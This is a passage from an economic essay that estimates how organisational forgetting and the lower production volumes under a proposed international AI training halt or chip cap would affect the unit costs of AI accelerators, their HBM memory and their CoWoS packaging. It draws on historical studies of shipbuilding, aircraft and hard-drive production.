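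The indirect share is harder to estimate. Of the $2,690 in gross savings on the B200, about two thirds came from the larger package and one third from denser transistors. Accelerators account for most of the demand for CoWoS and HBM, so their sales presumably paid for most of the development of both. Sales of phones and PCs paid for most of the progress in transistors, which would have happened even if far fewer accelerators had been sold.

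The indirect share must be lower than the nearly two thirds that results from crediting accelerator sales with the whole larger package, because the sales brought in much more revenue than the research required. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products rose from $11.3 billion in its 2023 fiscal year to $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Epoch AI. The $10 billion that its chief executive cited for developing its modern architectures is about a tenth of the fiscal 2025 revenue. Nvidia could probably have paid for the same designs with half the sales, though its suppliers might have built fewer factories and postponed some work on packaging and memory.

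Over the whole period since the mid-2000s, the indirect share was probably lower. GPUs began as graphics processors for games, and sales to gamers paid for much of their early development. Accelerators have made up most of Nvidia's revenue only in the past few years.

The solar estimates are close to the two ends of the indirect range. Economies of scale alone accounted for 22% of the decline in solar costs, and scale and private research together accounted for about half. For accelerators, a central guess is that about 10% of the decline came directly from volume and about 35% indirectly, so a little under half would depend on accelerator volume. Quarterly data on TSMC's packaging yields would narrow the direct range most.

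## Whether experience is lost when production stops

A factory that stops producing probably loses some of its experience, because workers find other jobs, suppliers turn to other customers, and people get worse at tasks they no longer do. Economists call this loss forgetting. Wright's law in its plain form doesn't account for it. Unit cost depends only on cumulative volume, which can't fall, so a factory that reopens after ten years would have the same unit cost as when it closed. If forgetting is fast, a halt could make chips more expensive to produce, instead of only slowing the fall in their cost.

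### Experience that decays

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple introduced a simple model of forgetting in 1990, and Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, applied it to aircraft a decade later. In its basic form,

E(t) = δ·E(t−1) + q(t)

where E(t) is the factory's experience in month t, q(t) is that month's output, and δ is the share of the previous month's experience that survives. Unit cost then follows an experience curve in E instead of cumulative volume. If δ equals 1, nothing decays and the model is the same as Wright's law.

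If δ is below 1, costs eventually stop falling at a factory with constant monthly output q. Its experience levels off at q/(1−δ), where each month's production only replaces the experience lost that month. At a δ of 0.96, that level equals 25 months of output.

Suppose a factory has reached this level and then runs at a tenth of its former output for two years. The share of its experience that remains is

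δ²⁴ + 0.1 × (1 − δ²⁴)

The table shows the result at three rates of forgetting, with a learning rate of 20%.

| Forgotten each month | δ | Experience left after two years | Change in unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 81% | +7% |
| 4% | 0.96 | 44% | +30% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 10% | +109% |

Without forgetting, a factory that had already produced 25 months' worth of output would add another 2.4 months' worth over the two years, and its cost would fall by 3%.

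The middle row probably understates the increase, because a learning rate estimated without forgetting tends to be too low. A firm that forgets has less experience than its cumulative output suggests, so it must learn more from each unit to reach the same cost. In Benkard's illustration, the same data fit either a 20% learning rate with no forgetting or a 25% rate with 5% forgetting. For aircraft, Benkard estimates forgetting of 4% a month and a learning rate of about 36%. At those rates, the cost in our example would rise by nearly 70%.

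### Liberty ships

Argote, Beckman and Epple tested their model on the Liberty ships, cargo ships that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. They concluded that the yards lost 15% to 25% of their experience each month, according to a 2025 book by the physicist César Hidalgo, quoted in the essay *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. At those rates, an idle yard would have 3% to 14% of its experience left after a year. However, labour hours on Ford's wartime armoured-car line kept falling after output had dropped sharply, which does not fit such a rapid loss.

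Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records in the US National Archives, which were detailed enough to control for the mix of ships each yard built. Some yards changed from Liberty ships to Victory ships, and a change of design undoes part of the saving from building the same ship repeatedly. An analyst who treats all ships as alike will mistake the extra hours for forgetting. Thompson's estimates of the rate of forgetting were much lower than the earlier ones, and the true rate "may well be zero".

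Later accounts of Thompson's result tend to leave out the zero. Grubler and Nemet (2012), in *Sources and Consequences of Knowledge Depreciation*, put it at 4% to 6% a month. Hidalgo puts it at 3% to 6% and infers that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right at 6% a month, but at 3% the yard would lose only 31% in a year.

Grubler and Nemet also cite a 2009 study by Kim and Seo, which estimated that 26% of experience was lost each month in building the same ships. Estimates for a single shipbuilding programme therefore range from zero to 26% a month. Thompson's estimates deserve more weight than the original ones because they are based on better records, but the rate remains uncertain.

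### The Lockheed TriStar

Commercial aircraft offer a better test than most military production, because orders for them rise and fall. Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984, with annual output varying from 4 to 42. Benkard analysed the company's records of direct labour hours for 238 of them.

Labour hours per aircraft at first fell along a normal experience curve. The 112th aircraft took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Then a slump in air travel cut production, and hours per aircraft rose. They were still high when output recovered, and peaked at the 181st aircraft, which Lockheed completed in March 1980. Keeping idle workers on the payroll would not by itself explain this timing, because hours per aircraft should then have peaked when output was lowest.

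Wright's law gives a learning rate of 30% for the first 112 aircraft but only 18% for the whole series, and it fits the whole series badly. Adding forgetting to the model explained more than three quarters of the variation that Wright's law had not. Benkard's preferred estimate of δ, the share of experience retained from one month to the next, is 0.96, so 61% of the experience Lockheed had at the start of a year remained at the end.

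Much of this loss probably came from workers leaving or changing jobs. Lockheed laid people off when orders fell and often could not get them back. Its union contract made the disruption worse, because senior workers whose jobs disappeared could take the jobs of junior colleagues. When Lockheed hired again, it had to fill vacancies from within where possible. As many as ten people could change jobs because of a single opening, so Lockheed had to retrain existing workers as well as new ones.

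A change of model also raised costs. From 1978 Lockheed built the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors, alongside the older versions. Benkard estimates that workers gained only 70% as much experience with one type from building the other as from building that type itself, and that the first -500 therefore took about 25% more labour than an older model would have. Ignoring this difference between models raises the estimated rate of forgetting from 4.0% to 4.8% a month.

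A rival explanation, that each aircraft takes more labour when a factory builds two types at once, fits the data almost as well as forgetting does. Benkard rejects it because the -500 became harder to build over about two years after its introduction, while the number of types stayed the same and output was rising. This is hard to explain without some loss of experience, although another problem that worsened over the same two years could have caused it.

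Benkard's figures show that Lockheed built at least four L-1011s in every year of the programme. The aircraft is therefore evidence about what happens when production slows, but poor evidence about a complete stop. Grubler and Nemet describe a long production halt during which Lockheed fired the plant's entire staff, but Benkard's figures don't support this.

### Strikes and missing parts

The economists Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski argue that earlier studies overstated forgetting because they left out ordinary disruptions. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) summarises their work on the L-1011 and the MD-80, a McDonnell Douglas airliner. Nickelsburg and Pilarski knew how the MD-80 production line worked because they had analysed the plane's costs as company economists in the 1980s.

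They first found that costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to their usual level. They then built a model that included strikes, parts shortages and the number of aircraft grounded for maintenance, because airlines sometimes demanded parts from unfinished planes. The model matched the MD-80's costs closely without assuming any forgetting. For the L-1011, they used a substitute measure because they had no data on parts shortages, and forgetting again mattered much less than earlier studies had found.

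The strikes are good evidence against very fast forgetting but don't rule out Benkard's rate of 4% a month. At that rate, a three-month stop removes about 12% of experience, which at Benkard's learning rate would raise labour hours by only 8%. At 25% a month, the same stop would remove 58%. Strikers also come back, and Clement notes that supervisors and managers kept the line running in the meantime. Layoffs during a long halt would do more damage than a strike of the same length.

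The parts shortages are a more serious objection to Benkard's estimate. Lockheed's suppliers also had to increase production after the slump, and late parts would have raised labour hours per aircraft at about the same time as inexperienced workers did. If so, Lockheed itself lost experience more slowly than 4% a month. Aircraft buyers would have faced the higher cost either way.

### What people take with them

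In *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, Brachet and David (2011) used data on ambulance companies and their crews to compare two causes of forgetting in organisations. They found that staff turnover contributed twice as much as the decay of skills among those who stayed.

Studies that Grubler and Nemet review show a similar pattern in other businesses. Service businesses such as pizza franchises, where annual staff turnover can reach 300%, lose 25% to 50% of their experience each month. Engineering design firms lose less than 5% a year. Only about 3% of their staff leave annually, and the firms keep old computer drawings for later use.

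Written records can preserve a lot of the experience gained in production. In the 1980s, developers built 350 megawatts of solar thermal power plants in California, and then nobody built another commercial plant of this type for 15 years. The original builder went bankrupt. But national laboratories had studied the plants carefully, and Grubler and Nemet credit the laboratories' reports with preserving much of the knowledge of how to design, build and run them.

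French nuclear construction is a less encouraging case. The reactor builder AREVA received no new orders between 1992 and its Olkiluoto project in Finland. A second reactor of the same design, at Flamanville in France, was a year late and 20% over budget after one year of construction. Grubler and Nemet suggest that skills had declined even in routine tasks such as checking concrete. But the design was also new, which alone could have caused delays.

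### Where chipmakers keep their experience

According to Benkard, learning in aircraft and shipbuilding comes mainly from workers repeating their tasks, while in semiconductors it comes from engineers fine-tuning the process. Benkard doubts that forgetting matters in every industry, and notes that the cases documented by then (aircraft, ships and service franchises) all had labour-intensive work and fairly high turnover.

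Much of what chip engineers learn takes a form that lasts, such as the mask corrections that GlobalFoundries and Nvidia made. Recipes, machine settings, inspection software and test programs also survive a production stop if someone keeps the files and the machines they were written for.

But a recipe doesn't record everything about how to run a process, and Hatch and Mowery found that some knowledge is lost even when a process moves between a company's own factories. A team that has worked together for years also knows which odd readings to ignore and which machine to suspect first. If its members leave, the faults they fixed stay fixed, but their replacements will take longer to diagnose new ones.

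Suppliers' employees also hold some of the knowledge. SK Hynix's HBM lines, for example, depended on Hanmi's service engineers. An equipment maker that lost most of its HBM orders might move such engineers to other products or dismiss them, and the memory maker could then lose their knowledge even if it kept its own staff.

Machines also change during a stop. Seals age, chambers collect contamination, and a machine that has been off may give a slightly different result from the same settings. Engineers must clean, adjust and requalify it before it processes production wafers. This is a restart cost more than a loss of knowledge, although both would lower yield in the first months after restarting.

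Even a large loss of experience would raise the cost of an established chip by less than the earlier table suggests, because yield starts fairly high. In the 4% row, 56% of experience is lost. If fatal flaws fall by 20% with each doubling of experience, that loss means 30% more flaws. Yield on the B200's logic dies would drop from 60% to 51%, and the cost of a pair would rise by 17%, to about $1,050. If failures in attaching parts to the package also rose by 30%, packaging yield would fall from 80% to about 75%, which would add roughly $420 to the cost of each B200. The cost of a new product with low yields would rise more.

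Much of the knowledge would also become obsolete during a two-year stop. Grubler and Nemet distinguish knowledge that an organisation loses from knowledge that becomes obsolete, and cite an estimate that research knowledge in the computer industry loses about 32% of its value a year. If a memory maker stopped producing HBM4 and restarted with its successor, some of the details it had forgotten would no longer matter. Missing a whole generation would be more harmful, since Cabral and Leiblein found no benefit from experience with generations before the previous one.

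### Chip and hard-drive factories that stopped

None of these studies measured forgetting in HBM or CoWoS production. Their rates come from ships, aircraft, power plants and services, so any forgetting rate for either is an assumption.

Idled chip factories could provide better evidence, but the length of the stop matters. When a power cut or a fire closes a factory for a few weeks, the staff remain and the company loses mainly unfinished wafers and machine time. A quick return to normal yield would show that the equipment had recovered, but it would reveal little about a stop long enough for engineers to leave. A factory that closes for two years and reopens with the same product would be a much closer match to a long stop. Researchers would still need its yields from before and after, along with records of who had left and which machines the owner had replaced.

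Discontinued memory products are harder to use as evidence of lost experience because the data are usually prices, not production costs. A shortage can raise prices almost tenfold, as it did for DDR4 chips, even if makers have lost none of their know-how.

The 2011 floods in Thailand, which stopped production at hard-drive factories and their suppliers, raise the same difficulty. Drive prices rose sharply, but the shortage would have pushed them up even if nobody had forgotten anything. The makers' accounts would also include the cost of repairing buildings and replacing machines. To isolate forgetting, a researcher would have to compare labour hours or yield for the same drive model before the flood and after the repairs.

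For HBM stacking and CoWoS, a loss of experience of between zero and 4% a month seems reasonable. The upper figure is Benkard's estimate for a labour-intensive business with heavy turnover, and that estimate may already include the effect of missing parts. A rate near zero would require makers and their equipment suppliers to keep most of their engineers working on the process, which is more likely if they expect orders to return soon.

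## What lower volume under a halt would do to unit costs

The argument that a halt would keep accelerators expensive to make has four premises: a halt reduces accelerator output, higher output itself lowers unit cost, the affected parts can still get cheaper, and nothing else replaces the lost learning. The evidence only partly supports the second premise, since the wartime records suggest that a measured learning rate of 20% should be reduced to between 12% and 17% to reflect the effect of output alone. How well the other three hold depends on the kind of halt and the part of the accelerator.

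### How far output would fall

Published plans for a halt mostly let chip factories keep running. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit below the training compute of several models released in 2025. People could still use existing AI. Governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones, and require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored facility.

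A similar draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It explicitly invites chip production to continue, because the chips would be valuable for permitted uses. It mentions a ban on all new AI chips only as an alternative if monitoring proved infeasible. Member states could normally expect approval to buy chips from each other, but they could not count on approval to buy chipmaking equipment, because a country could build factories and then leave the treaty. Existing factories would keep running under these rules, but new ones might take longer to equip, so output could level off even if demand kept growing.

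Stopping frontier training would remove a fairly small share of the demand for computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates that add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s used by the five largest frontier developers at the end of 2025. The world had the equivalent of 12 to 16 million in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development, including training, and the rest for inference (running finished models for users). If the other four did the same, the five developers' research and development took 19% to 26% of the world's AI compute.

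A ban on large training runs alone would directly remove less than that, because most R&D compute spending goes to other work, such as experiments (Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Small experiments might stay legal, although a lab would have less reason to run them if it couldn't train the model they are for. Scher and colleagues propose restricting the research too.

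Futurum Research (2026) estimates a larger share for training, 41% of spending on the AI infrastructure it tracks, down from 74% in 2022, and forecasts 28% by 2030. The infrastructure it tracks is a market of only about $39 billion, a small part of what companies spend on AI data centres, so Epoch AI's figures are a better guide to chip demand. In both estimates, inference already has a larger share than training.

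A training halt would also free existing chips for inference, which buyers could use instead of ordering new ones. The five developers' research and training chips were equivalent to about 3 million H100s, or roughly three months of sales at the 2025 rate. While chips are scarce, such a one-off loss of orders might barely reduce production, because the first cancellations would only shorten the queue of waiting customers. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and the four largest American designers took 97% of the world's HBM in the last quarter of 2025.

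The bigger uncertainty is whether demand for inference would keep growing. Cloud companies are spending most of their operating profits on data centres, and presumably expect better models to attract more customers. If models stopped improving, investors might conclude the existing chips were enough. Each chip can also do more inference over time. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

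A cap on the world's stock of AI chips would cut output much further. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 19 million chips sold from 2022 to September 2025. If a chip lasts five years, replacing that stock would take about 3.9 million chips a year, roughly a third of the rate at which designers were selling them. Replacement orders would be even lower at first, because more than 80% of the chips dated from 2024 or later. A 90% fall in output is therefore plausible for the first few years of a strict cap, even without a production ban.

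### Five years of lower output

Let Z₀ be cumulative volume when the halt begins, q the annual output afterwards, and t the number of years. If q stays constant, the number of further doublings is

doublings = log₂(1 + q·t/Z₀)

At a learning rate L, unit cost falls to (1 − L) raised to that number, as a share of its starting level.

Suppose output, and therefore cumulative volume, had been doubling every year before the halt. Annual output at the halt is then ln 2, or 0.693, times cumulative volume at that point. If output stays at that rate for five years, cumulative volume grows to 1 + 0.693 × 5 = 4.47 times its level at the halt, which is 2.2 doublings. At a learning rate of 20%, unit cost falls to 62% of its level at the halt.

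In the second row of the table, training halts but inference keeps growing. Output drops by a quarter, about the top of the range for research and training, and then goes back to doubling every year.

| Output over five years | Doublings | Unit cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling every year | 5.0 | 33% |
| Falls by a quarter, then doubles every year | 4.6 | 36% |
| Frozen | 2.2 | 62% |
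| Cut by 90% | 0.4 | 91% |
| Stopped | 0 | 100% |

A training halt would have little effect on unit costs unless it also slowed the growth of inference. If output fell by a quarter and then grew 41% a year, unit cost would be 51% of its starting level after five years.

The top row is an unrealistic forecast. Output would have to grow 32-fold, so total spending would rise more than tenfold even if each unit cost a third as much. Epoch AI expected yearly spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. Ten times that would be about a tenth of the world economy.

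Growth is also slower when measured in physical units. The chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 had nearly three times as much total computing power as those sold a year earlier, but their number rose only 20%, from 2.25 million to 2.70 million. Growth in computing power has slowed too, from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At the 2.5-fold rate, the formula would give 6.6 doublings in five years, but much of that growth comes from faster chips, which give factories no extra practice.

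CoWoS wafers are a better measure of production experience. Based on Epoch AI's capacity figures, TSMC will have made about 2.2 to 2.3 million of them by the end of 2026 and will be making about 1.2 million a year. Annual output will then be about 0.53 times cumulative volume, and capacity will have grown 43% in a year. The next table uses these numbers, with 43% annual growth instead of yearly doubling.

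| Output over five years | Doublings | Cost at 20% learning rate | Cost at 12% learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 43% a year | 3.1 | 50% | 68% |
| Falls by a quarter, then grows 43% a year | 2.7 | 55% | 71% |
| Frozen | 1.9 | 66% | 79% |
| Cut by 90% | 0.3 | 93% | 96% |
| Stopped | 0 | 100% | 100% |

After a five-year production ban, unit cost would be about twice what it would have been with continued growth if the learning rate is 20%, and about one and a half times if it is 12%. If output were frozen for five years instead, unit cost would be 31% higher than with continued growth at the 20% learning rate and 17% higher at the 12% rate. Frozen output would take about 14 years to reach the cumulative volume that continued growth reaches in five.

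Forgetting would widen these gaps. If makers lost 1% of their experience each month, they would have 55% of it left after a five-year stop, and at a 20% learning rate the unit cost would be 21% higher than when production ended. At 4% a month, the top of the range suggested for HBM and CoWoS, they would have 9% left and the unit cost would more than double. In the case of yearly doubling, 4% forgetting would raise the unit cost under a freeze from 62% to 77% of its starting level, and under a 90% cut from 91% to 146%. Continued growth would still bring it down to 33%, because the remaining experience would grow as fast as output.

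These figures for long stops are probably too high for a real product. Nobody is likely to restart production of a five-year-old accelerator, and yields that begin high would not fall far enough to double its cost.

A deep cut in output would have a larger effect, separate from learning, because fixed costs would be spread over fewer units. If 60% of a factory's costs are fixed, making a tenth as many units multiplies the unit cost by 6.4. The owner could avoid most of this increase by closing lines or moving machines to other products. Prices could fall even as unit costs rose, since a sudden loss of orders would create a glut.

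### Logic, memory and packaging

A halt would reduce volume much more for some parts of an accelerator than for others, because in 2025 the four largest American designers used about 90% of the world's HBM and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity but only 10% of leading-edge logic capacity. If all accelerator orders stopped, the drop in volume for HBM and CoWoS packaging would be close to the 90% cut in the tables.

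The figure for HBM is more likely too low than too high, because the rest of the market includes memory for other companies' AI chips, including those of the Chinese firms that stockpiled HBM in late 2024 before American export controls took effect.

Under a halt, TSMC would still gain experience making logic chips, because it would keep making them for phones and PCs. Apple alone probably uses more of TSMC's 3 nm wafers than the four accelerator designers combined. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC made about 2.0 million of these wafers in 2024 and 2025, and was making them at a rate of 1.6 million a year by the end of 2025. If over the next two years it made 10% fewer than it would at that rate, the unit cost at a 20% learning rate would end up only 2% higher than otherwise.

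Accelerators matter more to the 5 nm family, which includes the processes for Nvidia's B200 and B300. But even if that family had supplied every accelerator wafer in 2025, accelerators would have made up only about 16% of its output. Under a halt, engineers would still find most of the random flaws through other customers' wafers, but they would focus less on faults specific to very large dies.

Memory makers would lose practice in stacking HBM but much less in making the DRAM dies. Ordinary DRAM was in short supply in 2026, so they would have good reason to move wafers from HBM to ordinary chips, and their engineers would keep improving the DRAM process that both use.

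CoWoS has no comparable source of other demand. Other customers used at most 13% of its capacity in 2025, and some of that 13% may have been idle. Under a halt, TSMC's packaging engineers would therefore have few products to learn from, and those might have smaller packages that don't warp the way a B200 does.

If a halt stopped only frontier training, packaging and memory would lose far less volume than under a broader halt, because the chips that replaced training orders would be for inference, which also needs HBM and advanced packaging. Designers have been quickly increasing their chips' memory performance, and Epoch AI estimates that the total HBM bandwidth shipped with AI chips has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year.

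### Mature products and new ones

Wright's law has no lower limit on cost, but yield can't exceed 100%, so the savings from improving it are limited. Suppose 80% of the B200's packages and 80% of its memory stacks work, and half of the $2,900 price of its memory is the maker's production cost. If every die, stack and package worked, the B200's total cost would fall from about $6,350 to $4,500, or by 29%.

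In the earlier calculation, which used measured growth and a 20% learning rate, the cost fell by 50% in five years. Even perfect yields on the B200 could provide only a little over half of that reduction. The rest would have to come from faster machines, cheaper materials or a simpler design. With a 12% learning rate, the cost falls by 32%, which is closer to what better yields could achieve but would still require almost perfect production.

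Lower volume would prevent even less yield improvement in the most mature parts, such as packages made with the older CoWoS-S process, because their yields are already close to perfect.

A product that has not launched has yet to gain any of the yield improvements that come as production ramps up. Suppose a new accelerator has the same parts as the B200 but starts with a 40% yield on its logic dies and a 65% yield in packaging, the bottom of Epoch AI's ranges for the B200. It would cost about $8,400 to make. With yields of 70% and 95%, the top of those ranges, it would cost about $5,300, or 37% less, even if its memory got no cheaper. A halt that began just before launch would postpone all of that saving.

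New products also gain experience much faster than established ones. A factory with constant output doubles its cumulative production 4.6 times between the end of its first month and the end of its second year. At a 20% learning rate, that would cut unit cost by 64% if yield allowed it. Over the next two years, cumulative production doubles only once, for a 20% fall in cost. If output were cut by 90% after the first month, cumulative production would double only 1.7 times by the end of the second year, and unit cost would fall by only 32%.

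The savings lost to a halt therefore depend heavily on when it begins. Late in the life of the current generation, producers would lose a small saving on a product they were about to replace, but they would lose much more if a new memory stack and a new packaging process were both starting production. Makers can also raise yields before launch, as SK Hynix did with HBM4, so a halt on production would not necessarily postpone the entire improvement.

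### Learning without volume

Engineers can find most of the expensive faults with far fewer wafers than factories now process. After a 90% cut in volume, detecting the one-point rise in logic yield from the earlier example would take about two days of output instead of five hours, and the comparison of two HBM bonding settings would take roughly half a day. Neither delay is serious, because a chip takes weeks to pass through the factory.

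Engineers do need high volume to find the causes of rare faults, but each such fault adds little to unit cost. Suppose TSMC makes 1.5 million large packages a month and a fault ruins one in every 100,000. Engineers would see 15 failures a month at full output and one or two after a 90% cut, so finding the cause could take ten times as long. Meanwhile, the fault would add only about six cents to the average cost of a $6,400 chip. Many such faults together could still matter, and they may account for much of the gap between a 95% yield and a 99% one.

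This objection is strongest against a moderate cut in volume, because engineers need wafers to work on and the company needs revenue to pay them. A company that had lost 90% of its HBM or CoWoS revenue would be unlikely to keep all its process engineers on the product. It might keep them through a six-month halt with a known end date, but if the halt could last decades, as Scher and colleagues envisage, it would probably move them to other work.

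Some research would continue under most proposals. Scher and colleagues describe restrictions mainly on AI algorithms and on work that would make the treaty harder to verify. Phone makers would still pay for new logic processes, and equipment makers would still sell the tools for them. After several years of such research, a new accelerator could compute much more per dollar than the last one made before the halt, even without any learning from accelerator production.

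*Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay by Gwern, asks whether governments could delay brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer, by regulating chip factories. Gwern argues that if all research ended, factories could still make existing products somewhat cheaper, but prices would soon approach a floor. If research continued without the factories, its results would be of little use, because people could make chips only in small, expensive batches.

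The yield calculation for the B200 supports the first half of this argument, since its cost can fall only around 29% unless materials or machines get cheaper. It also shows why a ban on new designs would work differently from a ban on production. Gwern's essay quotes a proposal by the computer scientist Anthony Berglas for a moratorium on making faster computers. Factories could have kept making existing chips and moved down their experience curves, but they would have run out of savings fairly soon. According to a later account in the essay, Berglas stopped believing that such restrictions could work.

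The second half fits memory and packaging better than logic. Research on a new HBM bonding method would continue only if someone expected to sell enough HBM stacks to pay for it, and few products other than accelerators use HBM. New logic processes have customers outside AI. Gwern stresses how much volume a modern factory needs to recover its costs. A leading factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion by 2010. Around 2012, some 20 companies could manufacture at 130 nm, but only five could at 20 to 22 nm. These figures are old, but today's reliance on TSMC is consistent with the trend.

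Better tools could replace some of the lost practice. TSMC already uses generative AI to tune its processes, and could continue under a treaty that left existing models in use. It is unknown how much such tools reduce the number of wafers that engineers need, so it would be unwise to assume they could make up for a 90% cut.

### Costs after a restart

Wright's law without forgetting supports the claim that a halt would delay learning rather than destroy it, because unit cost would resume falling from where it stopped. But buyers could face higher costs for a long time. Suppose a production ban lasts three years, after which output restarts at its old level and returns to growing 43% a year. At a 20% learning rate, unit cost at the restart would be 55% higher than without the ban. The gap would then shrink, but not below about 41% while that growth continued. At a 12% learning rate, it would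 shrink from 28% to 22%.

The gap would close if the market stopped growing, because the three missing years of production would become a smaller share of a cumulative total that kept rising. It would also close if production restarted at a much higher level than before. Designers would have several years of unfilled orders, and any factories that had closed temporarily could reopen, but they could not immediately replace the output of factories that would have been built during the ban.

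New product generations would shorten the effect further if little experience carries over between them, as Irwin and Klenow found for DRAM. If more carries over, as Siebert and Gruber found, the lost volume would also raise the next generation's starting cost.

Progress that doesn't depend on accelerator volume would be available as soon as production restarted. Such progress accounted for 25% to 75% of the past decline in the cost of computation, according to the earlier estimate. Accelerator makers could therefore catch up quickly on savings from better transistors, but slowly on savings from their own packaging and memory lines.

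Hard drives are the main historical case in Gwern's essay. In October 2011, floods hit the centre of Thailand's hard drive industry, which made about a quarter of the world's drives. Shipments recovered by September 2012. Gwern recorded the cheapest drives on sale and found that prices did not then fall unusually fast and return to their old trend. A sceptic of experience curves might have expected them to do so if research had continued during the disruption.

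| Date | Gigabytes per dollar |
|---|---|
| March 2011 | 29 |
| March 2012 | 17 |
| August 2012 | 20 |
| March 2013 | 22 |
| August 2013 | 23 |
| March 2014 | 30 |
| August 2014 | 33 |

It took three years for a dollar to buy as much storage as it had before the floods. Gwern's forecasts assumed that prices would halve every year, which was too optimistic. Gwern also quotes records from the storage company Backblaze, whose cost per gigabyte fell 45% in the two years to January 2011, a rate of halving about every 28 months. Even at that slower pace, a dollar would have bought about 80 gigabytes by August 2014, more than twice the actual amount.

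Prices' failure to catch up is weak evidence about learning, because the floods removed too little output to explain it. If the makers had already produced five years' worth of drives at their current rate, and the floods removed a quarter of one year's output, a 20% learning rate would leave unit cost at the end of the year 1.4% higher than it would have been without the floods. The price of a gigabyte instead rose by about three quarters between March 2011 and March 2012. Shortage can explain the early increase, and mergers that left only three manufacturers may explain why prices stayed high. Backblaze also wondered whether the shift from PCs to tablets had changed the market. Prices were still falling more slowly years later, by 26% in the two years to January 2017, which suggests that the technology itself was getting harder to improve.

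In July 1993 an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical factory in Japan cut off most of the world's supply of a resin used in chip packages. An industry analyst quoted by Gwern says customers found alternatives within a week. A shortage of DRAM memory still lasted until the end of 1995, but the analyst attributed its length to other causes. The accounts of both episodes leave out production costs, so they can't show how quickly a factory recovers lost learning.

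Critics of an AI pause often raise a related concern about overhang, in which computing power would keep getting cheaper during the pause and developers could make a sudden leap when it ended. In online debates about whether this has happened with other technologies, some people have used solar panels as a model for AI hardware. As more people bought panels, manufacturers could justify more automation, and costs kept falling. They argue that inference chips could follow the same path even if research on AI models stopped.

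The solar comparison fits a halt that leaves inference growing. On the measured growth figures, unit costs would then fall to 55% of their starting level, compared with 50% without a halt, and developers could afford much larger training runs when the halt ended. A production ban would prevent most of this, since it would stop both learning and the accumulation of chips. But inference might not keep growing the way solar power did. A panel produces the same useful electricity each year whether or not panels improve, while demand for AI chips has grown along with the abilities of the models that run on them.
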